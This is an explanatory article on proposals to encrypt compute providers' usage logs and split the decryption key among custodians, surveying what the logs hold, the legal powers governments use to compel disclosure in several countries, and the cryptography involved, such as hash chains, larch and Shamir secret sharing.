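# Splitting custody of compute provider logs to limit government data requests

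## The proposal and the records it covers

Compute providers own large amounts of computing hardware and rent time on it to people who train or run AI systems. Like other businesses that charge by the hour, they record who signed in, from where, which machines they used, and for how long. Regulators would like to use those records to learn who is building powerful AI, but a government could also use them to watch people. Split custody is a proposed safeguard against that surveillance. The provider would encrypt its logs and several separate custodians would each hold a piece of the key, so a legal order served on any one of them would not produce readable logs.

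The proposal to split custody of compute provider logs has almost no history. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) mentions it in half a sentence. The paper is about AI systems that pursue goals over long periods with little human supervision. Judging the proposal requires knowing what the logs contain, and the fullest account of their contents comes from people who want providers to keep more logs.

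### Who keeps the logs

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines compute providers as firms that supply computing resources for developing and deploying AI. Its examples include Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, as well as companies such as Meta that mostly supply computing resources to themselves. The definition excludes services that only sell access to a finished model.

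Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI calculations) housed close together. Few companies can afford to build facilities that large, and unit costs fall as they grow, so many AI developers rent compute instead. One provider typically serves several AI firms, and far fewer companies can supply compute at this scale than there are banks. Heim and colleagues therefore see providers as a convenient place to regulate from. This concentration also means that one provider's records describe many otherwise unrelated organisations.

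### What a provider records

Heim and colleagues sorted the data into five kinds, based on conversations with providers and on the privacy policies of large and small ones. They use "node" to mean a single computer in a data centre and "cluster" to mean a group of nodes working together.

| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
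| Billing | hardware ordered, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster-level | power draw, traffic between nodes | Many do | To some extent, at a cost in performance |
| Node-level | how busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | To some extent, at a cost in performance |
| Workload-level | code, training data, training settings | No | Does not arise |

Saying that many providers collect power and network data is a compromise between two statements in *Governing Through the Cloud*. The main table marks these data as already collected, while the appendix says more cautiously that some providers collect them. Only customer and billing records can safely be assumed to exist at every provider. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, agrees that providers already hold the billing and usage data that regulators would want, but adds that each provider sees only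 its own customers and nobody sees all of them. A custody scheme that gathered every provider's logs into one encrypted pool would therefore create a target that does not exist today.

The customer records go well beyond the information needed for an invoice. They can include government identity documents, tax identifiers, bank details, information about the people in the customer's organisation, the language set on a user's device, and web cookies that record sites the user visited earlier.

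At the other end of the table are customers' code and data, which providers normally cannot see. Heim and colleagues say in one place that this is by design, and in another that providers will not look without permission unless the health of the cluster requires it or the law compels them. So at least part of the barrier is a promise with a legal exception. Confidential computing, which uses hardware isolation to keep data unreadable to the machine's operator, could replace more of that promise with a technical barrier.

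The information in the middle rows can be used to guess at the information in the bottom one. Researchers have trained classifiers on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which holds chip-level readings from over 3,000 jobs, and the classifiers told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Heim and colleagues doubt that this would carry over to a working data centre, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a small number of hardware set-ups. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Surveillance requires less accuracy, though, because an agency that only wants a lead can tolerate that error rate.

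### Prompts and outputs sit elsewhere

These records don't include what people type into a chatbot, which belongs to the deployer, the company that operates an AI system and serves it to users. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes what a full log of an agent would hold: the prompts, the web pages and other outside material the model read, its reasoning traces and planned actions, and its final actions and outputs. Deployers keep some of this for a limited time. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed vendor documents from May 2026, reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, with a zero-retention option, while Google's cloud platform has a 90-day standard tier and a 60-day tier for certain models.

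Chan and colleagues call these records of inputs and outputs "activity logs" and distinguish them from "compute provider logs". The distinction is less clear in practice. Google rents out chips and also serves its own Gemini models, so splitting custody of its compute logs would leave its prompt logs where they are. A customer who rents chips to run a downloadable model has no outside deployer, so only the customer holds the prompts, and the provider's metadata may be the main record that anyone else has. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that monitoring content in such cases might need advances in confidential computing.

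### What the records are for

Heim and colleagues give three purposes for keeping these records. The first is visibility, so that governments could see how much compute AI uses, which sectors use it, and who lacks access. The second is identifying customers, so that a provider can check for the necessary certifications or refuse service to a sanctioned buyer. The third is forensics. If an AI system malfunctions and causes financial loss or physical harm, the records help investigators trace how someone built and deployed it, and who is responsible.

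These purposes require very different degrees of openness. Visibility requires only aggregated, anonymous figures, so no official has to learn a customer's name. Forensics requires a named customer and a detailed, readable history, perhaps long after the event. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators get high-level usage figures on request, while the detail stays confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings require it. Split custody would apply to that last condition, because their suggestion leaves open who decides whether it has been met.

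Other proposals would use the logs more extensively. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that the law require large providers to log all access and usage against verified identities, and that regulators inspect the logs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits in which a provider compiles its allocation logs and billing records to calculate how much computation each customer received. It acknowledges that the method is "relatively invasive" and suggests limiting it to heavy users in high-risk jurisdictions.

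Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, are less concerned about customer checks. They think information on chip-hours, chip types and how the chips are connected would be enough for these checks, and providers already have it. They too see a potential for surveillance, but think privacy technologies could greatly reduce it if they prove feasible and secure.

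### The worry and two remedies

Most of Chan and colleagues' paper concerns agents that deployers run, where the deployer can keep the logs. But users can also download an agent and run it on rented hardware, which leaves no deployer to ask for logs. Late in the paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that compute providers could spot large deployments by their heavy use of resources and ask those customers for proof that they have oversight measures in place.

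A provider that watches deployments may be able to infer sensitive information about its users. A handful of companies dominate the market, so watching their users would amount to "monitoring much of society". Chan and colleagues also worry that lax security would let attackers in.

The phrase about society, taken literally, is too strong for the records that providers keep now. An ordinary person's use of an AI service appears in a compute log only as a small part of some company's load. Heim and colleagues defend their own scheme on related grounds, arguing that the workloads they care about belong to a limited number of corporations and that data protection law mostly protects people, with fewer limits on data about companies. But their scheme covers only customers above a very high threshold, while Chan and colleagues are thinking of everyone who runs something on rented machines. Businesses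 already rent by default when they deploy IT services, so the customer list covers a large share of organisations. If individuals start renting hardware for personal agents, the logs will also contain records about individual people.

*Visibility into AI Agents* offers "decentralized data custody schemes" as a remedy in two passages that are easy to confuse. The passage on compute providers proposes them for the providers' logs, alongside more transparency about data collection and about government requests for data. An earlier passage, on the privacy of records about agents, mentions custody schemes or data trusts (arrangements in which an independent party controls access on other people's behalf) through which users or accountable representatives would decide how the data is used.

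These are separate goals, and a scheme can meet one without the other. A single trustee who answers to users gives them a say, but one court order may still expose everything the trustee holds. Five custodians who each hold part of a key can frustrate such an order without consulting users.

Chan and colleagues do not say in either passage how many custodians there would be, who they would be, what each would hold, or what would happen if a judge ordered them to cooperate. Splitting a key is only one interpretation of "decentralized custody", which could equally mean that each customer keeps its own logs, or that different companies store different parts of the record in plain text.

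As of December 2026 there seems to be no published design or working system for splitting custody of compute logs, though one described only in a vendor's documentation would be easy to miss. The closest work deals with logs of what agents do. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) has the model provider, the tool provider and the deployer each keep their own log and disclose its contents only under legal process. Each also continuously publishes short cryptographic fingerprints of its log, which expose later tampering without revealing the contents. This spreads the evidence across several organisations, but an order to any one of them still yields its full log.

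*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) uses encryption instead. Each service that an agent calls signs a receipt of what it saw, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, not the log's operators, and posts it to a public log. However, the owner's key decrypts every receipt, so a government would need to compel only one person, and if the owner loses the key, past receipts become unreadable.

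The closest proposal for compute logs themselves comes from Heim and colleagues, who suggest that providers exchange information in some privacy-preserving way to catch customers who spread one training run over several providers. This suggestion also lacks a design, and it is meant to combine what providers know.

### A customer with 20,000 chips

Suppose a company rents 20,000 accelerators for 30 days. At 24 hours a day that makes 14.4 million chip-hours. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives the formula that turns such a record into an amount of computation:

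$$\text{operations} = \text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{active seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed at which a chip works. With a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100 chip, and a utilisation of 34%, the answer is about $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Heim and colleagues give a rougher estimate of 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach $10^{26}$, and dividing that by nine gives $1.1 \times 10^{25}$. Both figures are just above $10^{25}$, the amount of training compute at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The bill alone cannot prove that the customer crossed that threshold, because it only sets an upper limit. The company may have run fifty small experiments, or left the chips working at a tenth of their speed.

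Even so, someone who could read the whole log would learn a lot:

- the company's legal name, address, tax and bank details, and the names of the employees who manage the account, possibly with copies of their identity documents
- when those employees signed in, from which IP addresses, and on what devices
- which chips the company rented, how they were connected, and on what dates the rental began and ended
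- if the provider keeps cluster and node readings, whether the chips ran at a steady rate with little traffic to the internet, which suggests training, or exchanged data with the outside all day, as a service for users would

A competitor or a hostile ministry could conclude from these records that the company was probably training a model close to the EU threshold, and would know when the rental ended and which employees to approach. The records do not show the code, the training data or the purpose of the work.

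The provider needs these figures in readable form until it has billed the customer and no longer needs them to maintain the machines. If it then encrypted the log and kept neither the key nor a readable copy, its staff could no longer read the log, and neither could an agency that seized the files. If the key were split among five custodians so that any three of them could together reconstruct it, the agency would have to get three to cooperate, by persuasion or by law, before it could read anything.

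## How governments compel a log holder to disclose

Governments can make a company hand over customer records in many ways, which differ in who must approve the demand, what records it can cover, and whether the customer may be told about it. A judge usually has to approve a demand for a customer's files, but an official can often get the customer's name and payment details by signing a form.

### Demands under United States law

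The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs most demands that American investigators make of cloud companies. It applies to services that carry messages and to "remote computing services", which offer the public computer storage or processing. A firm that rents accelerators to customers is a remote computing service. A company that runs chips only for itself does not serve the public, so the Act does not protect its internal logs, and investigators can demand all of them with an ordinary subpoena.

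A subpoena needs the least approval. A prosecutor working with a grand jury can issue one without going to a judge first, and so can any agency that Congress has given that power. Under the Act, the government can use a subpoena to obtain only a fixed list of facts: the customer's name and address, session times and lengths, the type of service and its start date, network addresses, and the card or bank account used to pay. For a company renting 20,000 chips, these records would show who pays the bill, where employees signed in from, and roughly when the rental began, but not how hard each chip worked.

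The government does not have to tell the customer about a subpoena for these records. The provider may tell the customer unless a judge issues a non-disclosure order, which the Act permits if, for example, notice might endanger someone or prompt a suspect to destroy evidence.

National security letters also don't need a judge's approval. The FBI issues them itself, and the information it requests must be relevant to a counterterrorism or counterintelligence investigation. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the FBI can use the letters to obtain credit reports, financial records, and telephone and electronic communication records, but not the content of messages. Congress wrote the communications power for services that carry messages, so a firm that only rents out chips could argue that the power doesn't cover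 it. Microsoft and Google, which also run email services, would find that harder to argue. A senior FBI official can forbid the recipient to tell anyone about the letter, but the recipient can make the government justify the ban to a judge.

Intelligence investigators could once get a court order for any relevant business record. ODNI explains that, for most investigations opened since March 2020, these orders cover only transport companies, hotels, physical storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. Investigators therefore can't use them to get a cloud provider's records in those investigations.

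Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence each year submit their rules for choosing targets and handling data to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which mostly works in secret. The court reviews these rules but not individual targets. If it approves them, the government can direct American service providers to help it collect the communications of foreigners it reasonably believes to be abroad. ODNI estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. A target can be an organisation, so a foreign AI developer that rents American chips could become one if the government expected to learn foreign intelligence from it. The provider must keep the collection secret from the customer. The government has not published how far its directives reach into providers' own usage logs.

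In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of the companies that must help, after the surveillance courts had ruled that one company, still unnamed, fell outside the old definition. The new wording, which ODNI reproduces, adds any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or could, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Goitein (2026), in testimony published by the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, objected that the government could now compel help from a "dizzying range" of organisations. The Justice Department had promised to use the new wording only for the type of company in the court case, but a later administration could drop the promise. On its face the definition covers a custodian that only keeps a key share on a server, if the custodian counts as a "service provider".

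The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the automatic repeal of section 702 took effect on 12 June 2026, but existing orders and directives continue until they expire. Providers can challenge a directive in the surveillance court. If they lose and still refuse to comply, the court can hold them in contempt. The court reportedly approved the current rules in March, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives 17 March 2027 as the last day of collection. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

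Baratta (2026) reported in November, in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, that supporters of the programme want to renew it through the annual defence bill. One of the competing bills would extend section 702 unchanged. Another would narrow the definition of a service provider and require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans. The narrower definition matters more for split custody than the warrant requirement does, because it could determine whether the government can issue a directive to the custodians.

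Criminal investigators need a court order under the Stored Communications Act to get the rest of a provider's records about a customer. A judge must find specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation, a lower bar than probable cause. This order would cover the detailed part of a compute log: which chips the customer had, what they were doing, and how much traffic passed between them. The provider can ask the judge to narrow the order if it covers an unusually large volume of records or would be unduly burdensome.

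A search warrant has the strictest test, because a judge must find probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. In practice, American investigators use warrants to get customer content such as code, training data and stored messages. Investigators do not have to tell the customer about either the court order or the warrant, and a judge can forbid the provider from telling them.

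### What counts as the provider's record

All of these instruments depend on the recipient having something to hand over. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider to produce data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is in the United States or abroad. Before the Act, Google had lost cases over files that its systems moved between data centres in different countries.

Possession and custody mostly depend on who physically keeps the record. Control can also cover a record that someone else keeps, and American courts define it differently. Some ask whether a party has a legal right to obtain the record, while others ask whether it could get the record in practice.

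Suppose a provider's contract lets it tell the custodians to open a log whenever a customer disputes a bill. Under the first test, the provider probably controls the log because the contract gives it a right to the contents. Under the second, each time the custodians complied would be evidence of control. The provider could truthfully deny control only if its contract gave it no power to have a log opened and the custodians sometimes refused its requests. It would then also have to manage without its own old logs.

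The CLOUD Act does not require anyone to decrypt data. It lets the United States make agreements under which foreign police can request data directly from American providers, but those agreements cannot require providers to be able to decrypt data. So a provider that holds only ciphertext can satisfy a demand by handing it over, unless another law requires more.

### Demands in Europe, Britain and China

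The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets authorities in one member state send an order to a service provider's representative in another without first asking that country's courts to act. The provider normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. Member states must be able to fine companies up to 2% of their worldwide annual turnover for failing to comply.

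Who can approve an order depends on the data requested. A prosecutor can authorise an order for subscriber details, or for data needed only to identify a user. An order for other traffic data or for content must be approved by a judge or court, and the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. For these orders, the issuing authority must usually notify the country where the provider has its representative, and that country can object on limited grounds. The provider must keep the order confidential. The issuing authority informs the person concerned, but can delay this to protect an investigation.

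The Regulation covers services that store or process data for users if storage is a defining part of the service. Cloud storage clearly qualifies, but a firm that rents out bare chips has some room to argue that it doesn't. Companies must produce encrypted data like any other data, but the Regulation's preamble states that they have no duty to decrypt it. A European prosecutor who served an order on a provider with sealed logs would therefore receive them still sealed.

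In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to be able to assist with surveillance. The notice can require the company to change its system, including by removing encryption that it or someone acting for it has applied. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve the notice, and the minister must consider whether compliance is technically feasible and what it would cost. Officials still need a separate warrant or authorisation to collect any data. The company needs the minister's permission to reveal that it has received a notice.

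The best-known dispute over this power involved Apple. Newspapers reported in early 2025 that Britain had ordered the company to provide access to backups that only their owners could decrypt. That February, Apple stopped offering these backups to new British users. Customers could see the effect without Apple having to admit that a notice existed.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is much less specific. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep what they learn of it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for the necessary help. The law does not set out a procedure for courts to approve requests in advance, or limit requests to listed types of record. A custodian in China therefore could not object that a warrant was missing or that the law did not cover the type of data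 requested, as an American recipient could. Lawyers disagree about how much Article 7 adds to China's other security laws.

### What the US Constitution may protect

A statute that lets an agency demand records must still satisfy the constitution. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) applies this requirement to American rules on compute providers and reaches different conclusions for usage records than for encrypted content.

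The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. Courts ask whether the government has invaded an expectation of privacy that society regards as reasonable. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the telephone numbers a suspect had dialled, because the telephone company recorded them for its own business. Lu thinks courts will treat a customer's usage logs, hardware allocation and amount of compute purchased the same way. Several appeals courts have already refused to protect IP addresses.

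Lu argues that customers may keep this protection for content they encrypt. She compares encryption to a locked briefcase, whose contents can remain private even when someone else carries it. In more recent decisions, the Supreme Court has treated digital data as different in scale and sensitivity from older records, and has doubted that people freely choose to share it when they can hardly live without the technology. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also tell their cloud customers that customers remain in control of their own data. Lu acknowledges that courts have not settled whether customers have a reasonable expectation of privacy in data they store in the cloud.

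The legal scholar Orin Kerr gave the main reply in 2001. He argued that encrypting a message is like writing it in a foreign language, which never gave the writer a constitutional right against someone who translated it. In his view, the government can try to read any ciphertext it lawfully has. Lu answers that a key excludes outsiders in a way an unfamiliar language does not, and that the Supreme Court has since paid more attention to how people use technology. I find Lu's answer convincing as an account of where the law is heading, but it doesn't solve the third-party problem. One federal court in New York accepted that a man's passwords and encryption supported an expectation of privacy in his laptop, but still ruled against him on third-party grounds.

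In June 2026, after Lu wrote, the Supreme Court narrowed the third-party doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union had used Google's location records to find a suspect. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the government argued that the suspect had given up his privacy by sharing his location with Google, and the majority rejected that argument. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) reports that the court ruled 6–3 that obtaining phone location data in this way is a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

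The decision helps individuals more than companies. Phone location records show a person's movements throughout the day, whereas an invoice for 20,000 chips describes a commercial purchase. Someone who rents a machine for a personal AI agent could argue that the sign-in times and addresses similarly reveal their private life. For corporate usage records, Lu's pessimistic conclusion still looks right.

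Split custody would probably not move those records into her protected category, so an agency may be able to demand encrypted logs as easily as unencrypted ones, even if it has trouble reading them. Her argument concerns data that customers encrypt before the provider can read it. A provider has to read a usage log to bill the customer, so the customer has already shared the information by the time the provider encrypts it. A customer could point to a contract that promised sealed logs, but courts disagree about whether terms of service can change Fourth Amendment rights.

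Lu also argues that the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak, limits its power to force providers to write decryption tools. The government could probably require providers to report plain facts, such as the time and size of a training run. She considers software different because courts have treated some computer code as expression, and a provider that has publicly promised privacy would have to write code that contradicts its promise. Lu thinks a general backdoor would also fail because it would expose every customer to find a few dangerous ones.

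The dispute she relies on most began in 2016, when a judge ordered Apple to write software that would bypass the security of an iPhone used by a gunman. Apple objected, partly on free speech grounds, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before the courts ruled on the objection.

Critics of this argument, including the legal scholars Mark Bennett and Kyle Langvardt, reply that code which merely performs a function is not speech. Lu responds that a provider's encryption also expresses its views on privacy. Her response seems weak for a tool that engineers would build in secret and customers would never see. The decisions she cites on encryption code also concerned academics who wanted to publish it, and the court withdrew the most famous decision. Congress has required telephone carriers to build wiretapping capabilities into their networks since 1994, although that law generally does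 not require them to decrypt messages when they lack the key.

The free speech argument is even weaker for compute logs. The provider already produces a readable log before encrypting it, so an order to keep a copy might require only a changed setting, not new software. The provider would then have little compelled code to object to.

### BitLocker and the holder with a usable key

BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, can save a recovery key to Microsoft's servers so that locked-out owners can get back in. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026) reports that investigators in Guam, who suspected fraud in a pandemic unemployment programme, obtained a warrant for the keys to three encrypted laptops. Microsoft already held the keys, so it could give them to the FBI without writing a decryption tool. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly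 Turned Over BitLocker Encryption Keys to the FBI* describes this as the first known case of its kind.

The FBI already had the laptops and did not have to break the encryption, because one company, Microsoft, held a complete key that it could identify and send. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims*, Microsoft receives about 20 requests a year for BitLocker keys and often cannot help because the user never saved a key with it. The same kind of legal order, involving the same software, can therefore succeed or fail depending on where the key is stored.

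A provider that encrypted its logs but kept the whole key would be in Microsoft's position. If it split the key and deleted its own copy, it would be closer to the position of a company whose customer never backed up the key, except that investigators could still request the pieces from several custodians.

Microsoft's figure is unusually specific. The government's counts are much larger but provide little information about cloud companies. Each year from 2023 to 2025, the FBI issued 8,865 to 11,158 national security letters containing 29,203 to 37,267 separate requests for information. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024) found inconsistencies within and between the official sources on these letters, and format changes that make the sources hard to compare.

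A small number of orders can also reach many people. ODNI reports that three orders for business records under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2025 produced an estimated 268,369 unique identifiers, such as email addresses and telephone numbers. That total includes identifiers for everyone who had been in contact with the targets.

None of these figures measures how often a recipient contested a demand or persuaded a court to narrow it. Cloud and AI companies publish their own transparency reports, but a request listed as rejected may have been defective or have concerned data the company did not have. For example, Microsoft may have left BitLocker requests unmet because it lacked the keys, without challenging any of the requests in court.

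### What a government could demand from a custodian with one share

Lawmakers wrote most of these instruments for companies that hold records about customers. A custodian with one share of a log key holds only numbers that reveal nothing by themselves, so some of the instruments are poorly suited to such a custodian. No court appears to have ruled on a demand for a single share, so the table gives the most likely reading of each law.

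| Instrument | What it could demand from the custodian |
|---|---|
| Agency subpoena | A copy of the share, if the custodian can export it |
| National security letter | Probably nothing, since a share is not a communication, credit or financial record |
| Section 702 directive | Help with collection, if the custodian counts as a service provider |
| Court order under the Stored Communications Act | Probably nothing, unless the custodian is itself a communications or computing service |
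| Search warrant | The share, or the device that stores it |
| EU e-Evidence order | At most stored data, with no duty to decrypt it |
| UK technical capability notice | The ability to remove encryption, if the custodian is a telecommunications operator under the Act |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Whatever help the intelligence agencies consider necessary |

Of the ways to compel disclosure, the subpoena is the most awkward for supporters of split custody, because it needs no advance approval from a judge and an agency can send the same form to three custodians almost as easily as to one. The custodians could ask a court to cancel it, but they could not refuse on the ground that the log might incriminate the customer, because the right against self-incrimination belongs only to the person at risk.

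In threshold decryption, each custodian uses its share of the key to compute part of the answer. A subpoena would be less effective if the share sits in hardware that will not release it, because a subpoena can demand a document or testimony but is poorly suited to making someone run a calculation. Investigators would probably turn to the All Writs Act, an 18th-century law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. The government used it against Apple in 2016. In 1977 the Supreme Court allowed a similar order requiring a telephone company to help record dialled numbers, partly because the burden was small. A custodian that already runs the same calculation every week for auditors would have difficulty arguing that the burden is heavy.

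A custodian might also cooperate without any order. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids cloud providers from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but it may not cover a university or charity that only keeps a share. The custodian's contract would then have to forbid voluntary disclosure.

A government could order the provider to redesign the system. It could bypass the custodians by requiring the provider to keep a readable copy of each new log, or to copy the key before splitting it. It could also demand a lower threshold, so that one cooperative custodian was enough. These changes would expose future records. They would not open old ones if the provider had deleted its copies, although the government could still pursue the existing shares.

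American law gives the government no clear general power to order a cloud company to redesign its systems. The All Writs Act might support a narrow order in a single investigation. A section 702 directive can demand "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition", and lawyers could argue over whether that includes redesign. British law grants the power explicitly, and the orders are secret. Since 2024, British ministers have also been able to require certain companies to give advance notice of changes that would reduce the government's access to data. A provider under that duty might have to notify the government before it began splitting keys.

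## Encrypting the logs and splitting the key

Sealing a log takes two layers of encryption, and the individual techniques are standard. The first layer encrypts the log records. The second encrypts the keys to those records, and the custodians can remove it only by working together.

### One record, from creation to storage

Take the company that rents 20,000 chips. At the end of each day, the provider's software writes a record with the account number, the type of chip, the 480,000 chip-hours used and the addresses from which employees signed in. The provider adds the hours to the customer's bill and then seals the record:

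1. It generates a fresh log key, a random number for this record alone, and encrypts the record with it.
2. It encrypts the log key to the custodians' joint public key. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, but decryption takes the matching private key, and each custodian has only a share of that.
3. It deletes the readable record and the log key.
4. It computes a hash of the encrypted record and the encrypted key, and adds the hash to an append-only list. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file produces a different hash.

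An agency that then searched the provider's disks would find an encrypted record, an encrypted key and a list of hashes.

Giving each record its own key has two benefits. Public-key encryption is slow and suits short messages, so it makes sense to use it on a 32-byte key and encrypt the log itself with a faster method. Separate keys also let the custodians open one day's record without opening the rest of the year's.

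The provider should hash the encrypted record, because a hash of the readable one could reveal its contents. A usage record has so few plausible values that a competitor who knew the customer's name and roughly how many chips it rented could hash every likely combination and look for a match in the list. The hash should also cover the encrypted key, so that the provider cannot later swap in a different key and produce a different record.

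### What an append-only list can detect

In the simplest version of the list, each hash also covers the one before it. If $c_i$ is the encrypted record number $i$, $w_i$ its encrypted key and $H$ the hash function, then

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, c_i \,\|\, w_i)$$

where the bars mean joining the pieces end to end. If the provider alters record 500, then $h_{500}$ changes and so does every later hash. The provider could simply recompute the whole list, so the method works only if somebody outside has kept an earlier value. Sending the latest hash to each custodian once a day would take 32 bytes. The custodians would also have to compare what they received, or the provider could keep one list for them and another for an auditor.

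Many real systems arrange the hashes in a tree, which makes checking faster. A provider can prove that a record is in a list of a million with about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

Neither version helps with a record that the provider never wrote. If a provider rented chips to a sanctioned customer off the books, its hash list would still be consistent. A false record would also match its hash, because the hash only shows whether the record has changed since it was hashed.

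A partial remedy comes from research on petitions that stay secret until enough people have signed. In *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026), the service that collects encrypted signatures gives each signer a signed receipt. A signer whose entry goes missing can take the receipt to an independent auditor without revealing the signature publicly. A compute customer could do the same if its provider dropped a record, such as one of an intruder's sign-in. But receipts don't work when the provider and the customer both want to hide something, because the customer won't complain about the missing record.

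### Larch: no login without a log entry

A system can go further and make an action fail unless it leaves a log entry. *Accountable authentication with privacy protection* (Dauterman, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes larch, a system that does this for website logins. Someone who steals a user's laptop cannot log in to the user's accounts without leaving a log entry, but the company that runs the log cannot tell which websites the user visits.

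Larch splits the login secret between the user's device and the log service. With passkeys, for example, a website admits a user who can produce the right digital signature. The signing key is the sum $x + y$, where the log service holds $x$ and the device holds $y$, so neither can sign alone. To log in, the device sends the encrypted name of the website to the log service, which helps with the signature only if that entry is valid.

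The log service has to check the entry without reading it. It relies on a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The device proves that

- it encrypted the entry with the key that the user committed to when joining
- the entry decrypts to the name of a website
- the signature it wants is for that same website.

A thief who sends an empty or scrambled entry cannot produce the proof and so gets no signature.

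Dauterman and colleagues measured the system with a four-core client and an eight-core log server, on a connection they set to 100 megabits per second.

| Login method | Waiting time | Data exchanged per login | Size of log entry | Server cost of 10 million logins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | 150 ms | 1.73 MiB | 104 bytes | $19–38 |
| One-time code from an app | 91 ms, after 1.23 s of preparation | 65 MiB | 88 bytes | $18,086–32,588 |
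| Password | 74 ms | 3.25 KiB | 138 bytes | $2.48–4.96 |

One-time codes are resource-intensive because the team had to use a general-purpose method for computing on secret inputs, while it designed special protocols for the other two. The software is a prototype with a single log server and lacks protections a real service would need, such as an encrypted connection to the user.

The guarantee also depends on the login method. A thief who logs in with a password learns it and can then log in without larch, so larch can guarantee a record of only the first login to each site. Each passkey login needs a new signature, which larch logs. But a thief who gets into an account once may be able to add a new passkey and bypass larch from then on.

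In a data centre, the equivalent would be chips that start work only after an outside log service signs an approval, which it would do only after receiving a valid encrypted usage record. The overhead looks manageable. Approving every chip-hour of the 20,000-chip rental separately would take 14.4 million approvals. At the passkey rates, these would cost $28–55 in server fees and produce 1.5 gigabytes of log entries. The chips' owner would also have to send about 26 terabytes of proofs at those rates, and more in practice, because a usage record is longer than the website name used in a passkey proof.

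The harder problem is that the cloud provider would be checking itself. In larch, an independent website rejects anyone without a signature. A cloud provider owns the chips, the software that assigns them and the meter, so it could switch off the check or report 2,000 chips instead of 20,000. The proof would show only that the record is in the right form. Larch's guarantee would apply to a cloud provider only if the chips could not run without an approval and counted their own use in a way the provider could not alter.

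Such a system would also stop working whenever the log service did. To reduce that risk, Dauterman and colleagues suggest that each user sign up with $n$ log services and need only $t$ of them to log in. To get the full history, a user must then reach $n - t + 1$ services, which guarantees that at least one of them took part in each login. With five services and a threshold of four, a user can get the full history from any two services but cannot log in if two are down.

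### Splitting a secret

The simplest way to split a secret is to pick random numbers that add up to it. Larch splits some of its login secrets this way, and both parts are then needed. Custodians need a method that still works when a share is missing, because over several years one of them may close, lose its share or stop answering. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published such a method in 1979. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line.

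Suppose the secret is 11 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Whoever splits the secret picks a random slope, here 5, and uses the line

$$f(x) = 11 + 5x \pmod{17}$$

The secret is the line's height at $x = 0$. Each custodian gets the height at a different point:

$$f(1) = 16, \qquad f(2) = 21 = 4, \qquad f(3) = 26 = 9$$

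A line changes by the same amount at every step, so the first two custodians can work backwards from 2 to 1 to 0:

$$f(0) = 2 f(1) - f(2) = 2 \cdot 16 - 4 = 28 = 11$$

The second and third custodians would calculate $3 \cdot 4 - 2 \cdot 9 = -6$, which is also 11 modulo 17.

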